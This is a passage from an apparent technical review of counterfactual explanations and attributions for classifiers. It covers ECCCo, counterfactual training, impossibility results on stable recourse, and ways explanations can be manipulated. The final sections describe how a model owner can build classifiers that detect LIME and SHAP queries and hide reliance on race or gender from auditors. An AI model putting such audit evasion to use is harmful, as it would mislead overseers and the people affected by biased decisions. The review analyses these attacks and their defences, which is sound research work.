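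Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to keep the generator closer to the classifier by training it to turn the classifier's internal features into images. They calculate where the features would have to move to cross the decision boundary, then generate images along that path. When they penalised only the distance from the original image, the generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer, so they had to add a constraint that relates distances between images to distances between their internal features.

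Jeanneret and colleagues defend the generator-based approach mainly by arguing that people need explanations of classifiers whatever their properties. They add that making a classifier robust usually makes it less accurate, which matters especially in medicine. The first argument is sound, because if a lender used a fragile model to refuse a loan, explaining a different, robust model wouldn't explain that refusal. This justifies building explainers that work on fragile models, but it doesn't justify showing only their realistic results. In the pets example, an auditor could run both searches and compare 0.23 with 0.61. The gap shows that approval is easier to reach through unrealistic records, and the applicant can still follow the realistic advice.

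### Only as plausible as the model allows

Altmeyer and colleagues designed ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals, to produce counterfactuals that are plausible only if the model has learned what realistic inputs look like. As an illustration, they used two other methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image that still looked like the original 9, while REVISE returned a much more plausible 7. The network classified both as 7s with high confidence, so validity couldn't show which was more faithful to the network.

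ECCCo takes its standard of a typical 7 from the network itself. It uses the input's energy for a class, which is the network's raw score for that class with the sign reversed. Low energy therefore means a high score. The method minimises

L(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E(x′) + λ₃ S(x′)

The loss and distance terms are the usual ones. The energy term E pushes the input towards inputs that the network scores most highly for the target class, even after the decision has flipped. The last term, S, penalizes inputs for which the network's prediction is uncertain. It comes from conformal prediction, which lists all the labels that remain reasonable for an input at a chosen error rate. S grows with the length of that list.

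Altmeyer and colleagues measure implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class. They measure unfaithfulness as the average distance to inputs generated from the network. To generate these, they start with random inputs and repeatedly take small, slightly random steps that lower the energy. The table gives results on the California housing data for groups of ordinary networks and groups of joint energy models, which learn both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. Lower is better in both columns.

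| Models | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are about equally plausible for ordinary networks and joint energy models, so their plausibility doesn't show which kind of model has learned more about the data. ECCCo's implausibility, by contrast, falls from 1.94 on the ordinary networks to 0.69 on the joint energy models. On the ordinary networks, ECCCo is the most faithful of the three methods but the least plausible. This conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappears on the joint energy models, because what they have learned is closer to the real data.

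The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is less convincing. Its search lowers the same energy that is used to generate the examples it is judged against, so the test favours it. The gains on ordinary networks are also small. ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 0.243 for a simple network trained on handwritten digits, compared with 0.247 for the method of Wachter and colleagues.

Energy can also differ between models that behave identically. Suppose a network has one output for approval and another for refusal, and approves when the approval output is at least as high. The outputs could be 3a + 4b − 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 − 3a − 4b. The difference between them is the same in both versions, so the decisions and predicted probabilities are too. But in the first version, the energy term pushes every applicant towards ever higher income and savings, while in the second, the energy for approval is 0 everywhere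 and the term has no effect. Ordinary training doesn't determine which version a network ends up with. Faithfulness in ECCCo's sense therefore depends partly on internal numbers that don't affect the model's decisions. Joint energy training reduces this ambiguity because it also trains the outputs to reflect how typical an input is.

### Training on the model's own counterfactuals

For an ordinary network, ECCCo may faithfully return advice that no applicant could use. A developer can respond by using counterfactuals to improve the model. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) does this after training. Its method edits one visual feature at a time and checks which edits change the classifier's decision. These edits showed that a classifier trained to tell freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on railway tracks.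 After a person marks such a feature as irrelevant, the method retrains the classifier on counterfactuals. This raised average accuracy across images with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%.

Counterfactual training, which Altmeyer and colleagues introduced in January 2026, builds this kind of correction into training and needs nobody to inspect the counterfactuals. In each round, it takes some training inputs, picks a different target class for each, and searches for counterfactuals by gradient descent. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of

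L(θ, x, y) + λ_div [E(x⁺) − E(x_c)] + λ_adv L(θ, x_a, y) + λ_reg [E(x⁺)² + E(x_c)²]

- L(θ, x, y) is the ordinary loss on a training input x with label y.
- The contrastive divergence, E(x⁺) − E(x_c), compares a real example x⁺ of the target class with a finished counterfactual x_c, one for which the network's confidence in the target class has reached a set level. Minimising it raises the network's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual.
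- The adversarial loss, L(θ, x_a, y), is adversarial training on an unfinished counterfactual x_a, taken from the same search while it still counts as an adversarial example by size.
- The squared energies keep the scores from growing without limit.

In the loan model, contrastive divergence changes the weights by comparing counterfactuals with real borrowers. The model's score serves as the output for approval. The applicant's nearest counterfactual is at (1.36, 1.48), and a real borrower who repaid is at (3, 2), with 1.64 more income and 0.52 more savings. A training step changes the weights in proportion to these differences, so the weight on income rises about three times as much as the weight on savings. Once counterfactuals resemble real borrowers, the differences cancel out over many pairs and the contrastive divergence term stops changing the weights.

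The method can also protect features that people can't change. If the applicant can't change her savings, her counterfactual is (2, 1), and the method treats the real borrower as though he also had savings of 1. The remaining difference is (1, 0), so this term raises only the weight on income. The model then relies relatively less on savings, and she needs a smaller rise in income. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that protecting a feature reduces its relative influence in linear classifiers, under strong assumptions about the data. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they test the effect there by experiment.

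### Results on nine datasets

The experiments compared counterfactual training with ordinary training on four artificial datasets with two features each, four real tabular datasets and the MNIST handwritten digits. The tabular datasets include Cred, which contains records of credit card clients, and GMSC, the Give Me Some Credit data. ECCCo, without its uncertainty term, generated the counterfactuals both during training and in the tests.

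The table shows percentage changes relative to ordinary training, so negative figures are improvements. One measure of implausibility is the average distance to real examples of the target class, and the other compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples. For the cost figures, the researchers protected age in the real tables, one feature in the artificial data, and the top and bottom rows of pixels in MNIST. The validity figures come from searches that could change every feature. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

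| Dataset | Implausibility, by distance | Implausibility, by set | Cost, protected features | Validity, ordinary | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26% | −51% | −16% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circles | −59% | −94% | −43% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Moons | −20% | −8% (n.s.) | −5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlapping clusters | +2% (n.s.) | +28% (n.s.) | −41% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
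| Adult | 0% (n.s.) | −34% | −4% (n.s.) | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cred | −10% | −50% | +18% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| GMSC | −11% | −25% | −66% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | −6% | +70% (n.s.) | +35% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | −16% | −25% | −18% | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Plausibility improved on most datasets, but much of the average improvement comes from the artificial ones. On the five real datasets, the distance-based measure of implausibility fell by less than 8% on average. The other measure fell by 25% on average, but that figure includes an estimate for MNIST that is too uncertain to be informative.

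The average validity figures are also misleading. Overall, validity fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, but ordinary training did unusually badly on the circles dataset. On the other eight datasets, average validity fell from almost 1.00 to 0.90. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals. That may be true, but the figures for plausibility and size of change cover only the valid ones. On Adult and Cred, they leave out roughly 30% of the attempts on the counterfactually trained networks and almost none on the ordinary ones. If the failed searches were for people who needed the largest changes, the table understates how much people must change under counterfactual training.

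On Cred and MNIST, counterfactuals required larger changes even though the networks had trained with protected features. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the changes had to be larger to make the counterfactuals more plausible, and that this outweighed the benefit of protection. This makes sense for MNIST, where tiny adversarial changes were enough to fool the ordinary network. It fits Cred less well, because when every feature could change, the counterfactuals became more plausible and the size of the changes fell by 27%. On GMSC, the size of the changes fell by 66% with age protected, but by the researchers' own measure the network had become more sensitive to age, so protection probably doesn't explain the reduction.

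With no protected features, the changes required for recourse grew by about 2% on average, with large increases on some datasets and large decreases on others. This is compatible with Krishna and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes recourse require larger changes, because ECCCo doesn't look for the nearest approval. On an ordinary network, its energy term can take the search far past the boundary without bringing it near real examples. Counterfactual training gives the network energies that are more useful for this search. Some of the improvement in plausibility may also come from this, in which case an explainer that only looks for the smallest change would benefit less.

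### Plausibility and robustness from separate terms

Altmeyer and colleagues attacked the networks with projected gradient descent and with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature by the same amount in a single step. On the real datasets, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero as the attacks grew, while networks with counterfactual training lost much less accuracy. Counterfactual training had little effect on accuracy without an attack, except on GMSC, where it lowered accuracy substantially. On the artificial datasets, the attacks hardly affected any of the networks.

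The researchers also trained networks with only the contrastive divergence or only the adversarial loss. Contrastive divergence alone made the counterfactuals more plausible and the networks more robust. The adversarial loss alone also made the networks more robust, but the full objective made them the most robust. The full objective's gains in plausibility came mainly from contrastive divergence, which the researchers had given twice as much weight as the adversarial loss. On the Adult dataset, the adversarial loss mattered more, probably because the many categorical features made it hard to finish counterfactuals during training.

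This is good evidence that the link works in both directions. The adversarial loss tends to make counterfactuals more plausible, as the account based on off-manifold robustness would predict, even though it doesn't compare them with real examples of the target class. Contrastive divergence also makes the network harder to attack, although it doesn't directly penalize changes in the network's output when the input changes slightly.

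The two terms are not completely independent, though. Early in training, a finished counterfactual for a fragile network may be little more than the original input with some noise. When contrastive divergence lowers the target class's score for such an input, it acts much like adversarial training. Discarding any finished counterfactual that was very close to its original would have helped separate the two effects.

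Ordinary training is also a weak baseline. Altmeyer and colleagues say they did not try to beat the best methods for robustness or for generating data, and the single-term versions are only rough substitutes for those methods. Their standard network had one hidden layer of 32 units, so the results may not apply to large image classifiers. The method was sensitive to its settings, and weak control of the energies often made counterfactuals less plausible and required larger changes to the input.

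The choice of explainer during training also mattered. ECCCo generally worked best, while REVISE usually worked worst and often made the networks' counterfactuals less plausible. This supports the objection to generators. If the autoencoder has already made a counterfactual realistic, comparing it with a real example reveals little about the network's own mistakes, so training has little to correct.

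On the artificial datasets, counterfactual training also worked when it began halfway through training, which suggests that a lender could apply it to an existing model instead of training a new one. But the retrained model might decide some cases differently, so the lender would still need the old model to explain past decisions.

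## Whether a single explanation can be both stable and useful

Suppose a lender refuses two applicants whose records differ only by a rounding error. The applicants would expect the same advice, but neither a robust model nor an exact search for the closest counterfactual guarantees that explanations will be stable in this way. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no explanation method can both be stable and point everyone who could get a better decision towards one.

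### What the theorem rules out

Fokkema and colleagues treat an explanation as a list of numbers, one per feature, that gives a direction in the input space. Feature attributions already have this form. A counterfactual explanation also has it if the lender states the recommended change. For example, an applicant at (1, 1) whose counterfactual is (2, 1) receives (1, 0).

Suppose a person can change her features by at most a distance δ and has a goal, such as approval or a credit score higher by some amount τ. An explanation method is recourse sensitive if, whenever she can reach points that meet her goal, the explanation points towards one of them. The length of the explanation doesn't matter. If she can't reach her goal, the method may return anything. Closest counterfactuals always meet this requirement.

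The other requirement is continuity, which means that as one input approaches another, its explanation must approach the other's explanation. This is a weak form of stability, because the explanation can still change rapidly as long as it doesn't jump.

According to the theorem, for any δ above 0 there is a continuous model for which no explanation method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem requires three weak conditions: the goal depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, the goal is neither impossible nor already met, and the input space contains a line segment longer than δ along which people can move. The result covers LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, but only for some models.

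### Why a continuous explanation must fail someone

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for f(x) = x², with a single feature x. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Moving right by 2 changes the output by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4, which is at least 1 if x is −0.75 or more. By symmetry, moving left by 2 works if x is 0.75 or less.

Anyone below −0.75 therefore needs a negative explanation, and anyone above 0.75 needs a positive one. Between these points, either sign is acceptable. A continuous explanation that goes from negative to positive must equal 0 somewhere in between. An explanation of 0 gives the person there no direction, even though she could have reached her goal by moving either way.

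If people could move by only 0.5, those at 0.75 or above could reach the goal by moving right, and those at −0.75 or below could reach it by moving left. Nobody in between could reach it, so the explanation could pass through 0 there without ruling out a move that would have worked. The conflict arises when people can move far enough that those in the middle can reach the goal in either direction.

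SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an input, gives the explanation 2x for this model. This explanation is continuous, but it is 0 at x = 0, so it doesn't show a person there which way to move. Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure with an automated check of profile pictures, which accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Someone who is as grey as the background could pass by making the background either darker or lighter. For one rejected picture, every method they tried gave all pixels the same value. That value was 0 for the gradient methods and large and positive for one version of LIME. Brightening every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these explanations showed how to get the picture accepted.

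As stated, the theorem allows the jump to be tiny, because recourse sensitivity ignores the explanation's length. For example, an explanation that equals 2x everywhere except at 0, where it is 0.001, is recourse sensitive and jumps by only 0.001. A counterfactual must also specify how far to go. In this example every valid target is either at most -1 or at least 1, so the counterfactual jumps by at least 2 where the advice switches from left to right.

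### An unstable explanation of a robust model

Fokkema and colleagues also give an example with two features and the score f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, where ‖x‖ is the straight-line distance from (0, 0). The model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and approves everyone else. The closest counterfactual is (1, 0) for the input (0.01, 0) and (−1, 0) for the input (−0.01, 0). The inputs are 0.02 apart, but their counterfactuals are 2 apart.

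Both inputs have a margin of 0.99, almost the largest for any refused person in this model, so no smaller change alters either decision. Yet a change of 0.02 reverses the advice, which shows that a robust model does not guarantee a stable explanation.

Larger margins even allow larger jumps between the counterfactuals of nearby inputs. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that if two inputs are at most ε apart, the distance between their closest counterfactuals is at most 2ε plus twice the distance from the first input to its counterfactual. In the circle example this bound is 2.02, barely above the true distance of 2, although they call it loose. If training for robustness widened the circle to a radius of 1.5, the margin at the centre would rise to 1.5 and the jump to 3. Explanations are much steadier near the edge, where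 the counterfactuals for (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.02) are only about 0.02 apart.

In the disc example, closest counterfactuals can change abruptly, but other useful explanations might not. If people can move by 2, the lender can send everyone to (1, 0), and the recommended change varies smoothly with the input. This is poor advice for someone at (−0.99, 0), who would have to move 1.99 when 0.01 is enough. If people can move by at least 1 but less than 2, this solution fails. Close to the edge, the explanation can never point straight across the circle, and a continuous field of arrows with that property must be 0 somewhere inside, which means it recommends no change there.

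### Whether similar people need similar advice

Artelt and colleagues defend stability as a matter of fairness, using the example of two financially similar applicants, one of whom needs a slightly higher income while the other needs a much higher income and other changes too. Exact closest counterfactuals can't differ this much in the effort they require if distance measures effort well. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, show that when two people have the same decision, the distances to their closest counterfactuals differ by at most the distance between the two people, because the first person could move to the second person's position and continue from there. In the disc example, both people are 0.99 from their closest counterfactuals, and only the direction changes abruptly.

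The direction of the recommended change can still matter. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 2 or savings of at least 2. An applicant with an income of 1.01 and savings of 1 is told to raise her income to 2, while one with an income of 1 and savings of 1.01 is told to raise his savings to 2. The two changes are the same size, but the first applicant may be unable to earn more and quite able to save more.

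If a person moves in a straight line towards her closest counterfactual, it remains the closest all the way, so the advice won't reverse after she starts. But a small correction to her record beforehand could reverse it, and someone who knows where the advice changes abruptly could exploit that.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) discusses another kind of continuity, the rule that similar people should get similar decisions. A very close counterfactual can show that a model breaks this rule somewhere, but not that the applicant's decision is the wrong one. In the disc, the model breaks the rule at the edge, where decisions jump even though the recommended change shrinks smoothly to 0. Explanations jump at the centre instead, where everyone nearby gets the same refusal.

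Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity before recourse, because the explanation is meant to help people change the decision. This seems right when a person gets only one explanation, since a continuous explanation has little value if it is useless to the people with the most options.

### How many people are near a jump

Under mild conditions, the closest counterfactual jumps only at inputs where two or more counterfactuals are equally close. In the disc, the centre is the only such input. For a goal such as approval, these inputs always have zero total area, but they also affect people whose inputs are nearby, because a small change can make their closest counterfactual jump.

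Suppose refused applicants are spread evenly over the disc, and count someone as affected if a change of 0.02 in her record could move her counterfactual by more than 1. Only those within about 0.023 of the centre are affected, which is about 0.05% of refused applicants. If the model instead refuses everyone whose first feature is between −1 and 1, the ties form a whole line, and 2% of refused applicants are within 0.02 of it. If errors in the records are ten times as large, the shares rise to about 5% and 20%. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show how serious the problem is for a particular lender, because that depends on the shape of the boundary and where the lender's applicants are.

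The conditions for ties are common. Fokkema and colleagues expect them in decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one added squared feature. They also show that when each person can change only one feature, an explanation can be both stable and useful exactly when everyone who has recourse can be assigned one feature and one direction so that groups with different assignments never touch. The income-or-savings model fails this test if people can raise either feature by up to 1, because some applicants can succeed only through income, others only through savings, and those who could use either connect the two groups.

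Defining a counterfactual explanation as the closest point is also still common. Ganesh and colleagues note that this definition remains popular in research on the fairness and long-term effects of recourse.

### Models with convex approval regions

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if a model's score is continuous and the region it approves is convex, every refused person has exactly one closest counterfactual in l2 distance. Closest counterfactuals are then both continuous and recourse sensitive.

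When the target region is convex, the closest counterfactuals for two inputs are never further apart than the inputs, which is a stronger guarantee than continuity. In the loan model with the score 3a + 4b − 10, applicants at (1, 1) and (1.1, 1) are 0.1 apart, while their counterfactuals, (1.36, 1.48) and about (1.42, 1.43), are 0.08 apart.

This guarantee depends on the l2 norm. If a lender approved everyone with a + b of at least 3, the applicant at (1, 1) could reach (2, 1), (1, 2) or any point between them by moving the same l1 distance of 1. An explainer might send two similar applicants to opposite ends of that line. The guarantee also covers only people outside the convex region. If a model approves everyone inside a circle, similar refused applicants get similar advice, but similar approved applicants near the centre may get very different answers when they ask what would have led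 to refusal. The guarantee covers both groups only if both regions are convex, which requires a straight boundary.

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) uses convexity to find counterfactuals that should also survive retraining. It looks for the closest point to the input at which every model in a family of almost equally accurate models gives the desired outcome. For linear models, such points form a convex region, so the counterfactual is unique, and when the input changes, the counterfactual moves no further than the input does. For neural networks, the method still guarantees that every model in the family gives the desired outcome, but it no longer guarantees uniqueness or stability, because the region is convex in the values of the network's last hidden layer but not necessarily in the features that an applicant can change.

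As a related solution, Fokkema and colleagues suggest explaining the decision through more abstract features in which the model is linear. For the profile pictures, "increase the contrast" would be stable advice, and the person could choose whether to make the background lighter or darker. This requires finding features that suit the model and that people understand.

### Giving people several options

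The theorem concerns methods that return a single explanation. Fokkema and colleagues propose returning a set of options instead. In the disc, every point on the circle is between 0.99 and 1.01 from both (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0). If the explanation is the set of all boundary points within 1.01 of a person, both people receive the same set, the whole circle, and every option in it is valid.

Leofante and Potyka develop this idea for classifiers in general. Their ideal explainer returns every counterfactual whose cost is at most ε above the minimum. If two people with the same decision are less than ε/2 apart, each person's closest counterfactual must appear in the other's set. Moving from one person to the other can raise the cost of that counterfactual by at most ε/2 and lower the minimum cost by at most ε/2, so the counterfactual's cost stays within ε of the minimum.

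Such a set can still change suddenly. In the model that refuses everyone whose first feature is between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.02, someone at 0.01 can move right by 0.99 or left by 1.01, and the set contains both options. Someone at 0.02 can move right by 0.98, but moving left by 1.02 exceeds the limit of 1.00 (0.98 + ε), so the set excludes it. This jump does much less harm than the original one because the second person loses only the second-best option.

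The complete set can be infinite, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it with a few different options. Their algorithm finds the training examples closest to the input that the model decides differently. It keeps only those that lie in sufficiently different directions, then moves each one towards the input until it is almost at the decision boundary. They compared this with DiCE, a widely used method that searches for diverse counterfactuals by gradient descent, and allowed each method at most five options per person. They then added random noise to each input and compared the options for the original and noisy versions, measuring how far each option was from the nearest one in the other set. The table gives average l2 distances for small neural networks on three of their five datasets.

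| Dataset | Shift under noise, Leofante and Potyka | Shift under noise, DiCE | Cost, Leofante and Potyka | Cost, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| no2 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Online news | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.47 |

The new method's counterfactuals shifted less than DiCE's on all three datasets, and it took at most 0.3 seconds per input, while DiCE took more than a minute. But its counterfactuals were also about half as far from the input, and closer counterfactuals have less room to move. As a share of that distance, the shift was about 17% for both methods on the diabetes data. The new method was clearly steadier on this measure only on the news data, at 28% against 41%. Both methods return several counterfactuals, so the comparison doesn't test whether several are steadier than one, and the argument for sets rests mainly on the theory.

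### Plausible counterfactuals under noise

Artelt and colleagues propose replacing the closest counterfactual with the closest plausible one, which must lie where examples of the target class are dense enough. They tested this on datasets of wines, breast tumours and handwritten digits. The classifiers were softmax regression, decision trees and GLVQ, which compares each input with a few typical examples of each class. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature and measured how far the counterfactual moved. The table gives the median l1 distances.

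| Dataset | Softmax, closest | Softmax, plausible | Tree, closest | Tree, plausible | GLVQ, closest | GLVQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10.16 | 1.87 | 9.25 | 2.42 | 9.95 | 1.74 |
| Tumours | 24.04 | 22.48 | 24.05 | 23.11 | 23.34 | 21.42 |
| Digits | 53.71 | 48.78 | 56.56 | 49.40 | 57.66 | 49.46 |

Plausible counterfactuals were more stable in all nine comparisons. The improvement was 74% to 83% for the wine dataset, but only 4% to 14% for the other two.

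Most of the movement of the closest counterfactuals probably came from the inputs moving, not from jumps. Noise of this size moves each feature by about 0.8 on average, so the inputs moved by a total of about 10 in the wine data (13 features), 24 in the tumour data (30 features) and 51 in the digits data (64 features). The closest counterfactuals moved by similar amounts, as they should if they stay close to the inputs. The plausible ones moved less because the density requirement draws them towards the same typical cases. Giving everyone the same counterfactual would score perfectly on this measure, however much they would have to change to reach it.

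The same problem affects a theoretical result in the paper. For a linear classifier with d features and this kind of noise, Artelt and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the two counterfactuals is d − 1, which they call a "curse of dimensionality". But the expected squared distance between the inputs is d, so the counterfactuals move slightly less than the inputs do. The change recommended to the person varies even less, with an expected squared difference of 1 regardless of the number of features.

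Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible doesn't always remove ties either. Suppose the approved cases in the disc example are all close to (2, 0) or (−2, 0). The two people near the centre then get plausible counterfactuals about 4 apart instead of 2. If all the approved cases are near (2, 0), the requirement does remove the jump, because both people get counterfactuals near that point.

### Impossibility results from axioms

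*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves further impossibility results, but none concerns small changes to an input. It defines nine properties an explainer might have and identifies seven combinations that no explainer can satisfy. The property closest to stability is Equivalence, which requires all inputs with the same decision to receive the same explanations.

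No explainer can satisfy Equivalence together with three other properties. Success requires at least one explanation for every input, Non-Triviality forbids empty explanations, and Novelty requires every feature value in an explanation to differ from the input's. The proof uses a model with two yes-or-no features that makes one decision if the features match and another if they differ. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) get the same decision, so Equivalence requires them to share an explanation. Novelty allows only 1s in an explanation of the first input and only 0s in an explanation of the second, so a shared explanation would have to be empty, which Non-Triviality forbids.

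These two inputs differ in every feature, so the proof doesn't apply to applicants who are almost identical. The framework also gives each feature a finite number of values, so continuity has no direct meaning in it. Amgoud and Cooper leave the robustness of their new types of explanation to future work.

One of those types suggests another way to give stable advice. Without Novelty, the other three properties are compatible, and an explainer can satisfy them by listing the combinations of feature values that always avoid the decision. For the income-or-savings model, the lender could tell every refused applicant that either an income of 2 or savings of 2 is enough. This list is the same for everyone, so it can't jump. Listing works less well for the linear loan model, where the savings an applicant needs depend on her income, so a complete list would need a separate entry for almost every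 income.

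## How explanations can be manipulated

Explanations that change sharply between similar inputs are a problem even when nobody is manipulating them. Someone can also manipulate explanations deliberately, by searching for a small change that produces the explanation they want people to see or by building a model whose explanations mislead. These manipulations exploit different weaknesses, so a defence against one may not stop another. Making the model robust, for instance, blocks only some of them.

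### Changing the attribution but not the decision

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to photographs that would alter a network's feature attribution but not its label. They tested three attribution methods on 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly. After a barely visible change to a photograph of a trailer truck, the network still labelled it correctly, but all three attributions now pointed to the cloud above the truck.

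Some of this instability occurs without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by a small fixed amount, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes of the same size disrupted the attributions much more. They warn that a doctor who uses an attribution to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong place, even when the model's diagnosis is right.

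Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new attribution looks like. They tested six attribution methods on 100 photographs each. In one case, they gave a photograph of a dog the attribution of a photograph of a cat. In another, they made the attribution show the words "this explanation was manipulated". The labels never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

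### Why the attribution can move so far

A decision depends on which side of the threshold the score falls, while a gradient depends on how steeply the score rises. A small ripple in the score can change its slope a great deal without changing its height much. Suppose the lender adds such a ripple to the loan model:

3a + 4b − 10 + 0.01 sin(500(b − 1))

The ripple never changes a score by more than 0.01, so the applicant at (1, 1) still scores −3 with a margin of about 0.6. But the gradient there is now (3, 9) instead of (3, 4). If her savings rise by 0.0063 and her income falls by 0.0084, her score stays exactly the same, but the gradient becomes (3, −1), so savings go from being the most important feature to seeming to count slightly against her.

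Dombrowski and colleagues express this through curvature. The inputs with a given score form a surface, and the gradient at each input is at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. They prove that

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |κ| · d(p, q)

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are two nearby inputs with the same score, κ is the largest curvature in the area, and d is the distance along the surface. In the ripple example, the gradient turns by 90 degrees over a distance of about 0.012, so the curvature must exceed 100 somewhere. The original loan model has no curvature, which is why its gradient never changes. Many neural networks are built from flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, where the curvature is unlimited. Smoothing out those kinks when computing the explanation is therefore one possible defence.

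The margin does not limit curvature, so a robust model can still have attributions that are easy to manipulate. In one respect the margin makes the attack easier, because the attacker needs the decision to stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction in which an attribution changes fastest can be perpendicular to the direction in which the score changes fastest. They also point out that the gradient is accurate both before and after the attack, since the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs. An explanation may therefore be unstable because it faithfully reflects an unstable model.

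Training a network to have stable attributions can also make its decisions harder to attack, as Boopathy and colleagues found in work described by Baniecki and Biecek. But a developer who tests only the decisions learns little about the attributions.

### Models that treat an auditor's questions differently

A model's owner can mislead an auditor without changing anyone's record. LIME and SHAP both query the model with altered versions of the input, many of them unlike any real case. The owner can therefore control the explanation by choosing how the model responds to unrealistic inputs.

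Suppose every real applicant's savings equal her income. The original model, 3a + 4b − 10, and a second model, 7b − 10, then give each real applicant the same score. To explain the refusal at (1, 1) against an average applicant at (2, 2), SHAP also needs the scores at (1, 2) and (2, 1), where there are no real applicants. It assigns −3 to income and −4 to savings with the original model, as before, but 0 and −7 with the second. A lender that didn't want income to appear in its explanations could switch to the second model without changing any decisions.

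Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested a more extreme version. Their models decided real cases purely by race or gender, but used a harmless decoy feature for inputs that looked artificial. The datasets were COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 American communities. The table shows how often the manipulation kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation, and how often the models built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased rule.

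| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decision as the biased rule (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on every real case, so LIME failed completely. The evidence against SHAP is weaker. On Communities and Crime, the model built to fool SHAP disagreed with the biased rule on a quarter of its decisions. Decisions based on a decoy unrelated to race would match that rule about half the time by chance, so the model may have used the decoy for about half of the real communities. If so, explanations that named the decoy were correct for those communities.

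The manipulation works only if the model can distinguish an auditor's queries from real cases. When Slack and colleagues made it worse at this, both LIME and SHAP again identified race as the most important feature. Models built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) later repeated the COMPAS attack and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detected the bias better. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reran the same set-up and describes its own explainer as invulnerable to the attack. This is encouraging, but the attack was designed for LIME and SHAP, so it is a weak test of a different explainer.

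Ordinary model robustness would not have prevented this. In these experiments, LIME's queries added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature, which moved them far outside the radius that adversarial training usually protects. If a model gave the same decision across that distance, LIME would have no variation in the decisions to explain. A robust model can also discriminate by race as much as a non-robust one.

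Robustness gives more protection to gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's behaviour on the data manifold doesn't determine its slope in directions that leave the manifold, so an owner can choose those slopes freely. Requiring a minimum margin restricts that choice. Many linear models give the same scores as the loan model when savings equal income. If the applicant's l2 margin must be at least 0.4, the lender can still put all the weight on either feature. If it must be at least 0.6, both weights have to be between 3 and 4. The largest margin any of these models can have is 0.61, so robustness settles the attribution only when the required margin is close to the largest the data allow.

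### Cheaper recourse after a small shift

Many counterfactual searches start at a person's record and move step by step towards a better score, so where they end can depend on where they start. Suppose a model has one feature, refuses everyone whose value is between −0.1 and 3, and gives its lowest score at 0. For a person at 0.01, the search moves right and reaches approval at 3, a change of 2.99. If the lender first shifts the record to −0.01, the search moves left and reaches approval at −0.1, which is only 0.11 from the person's real position.

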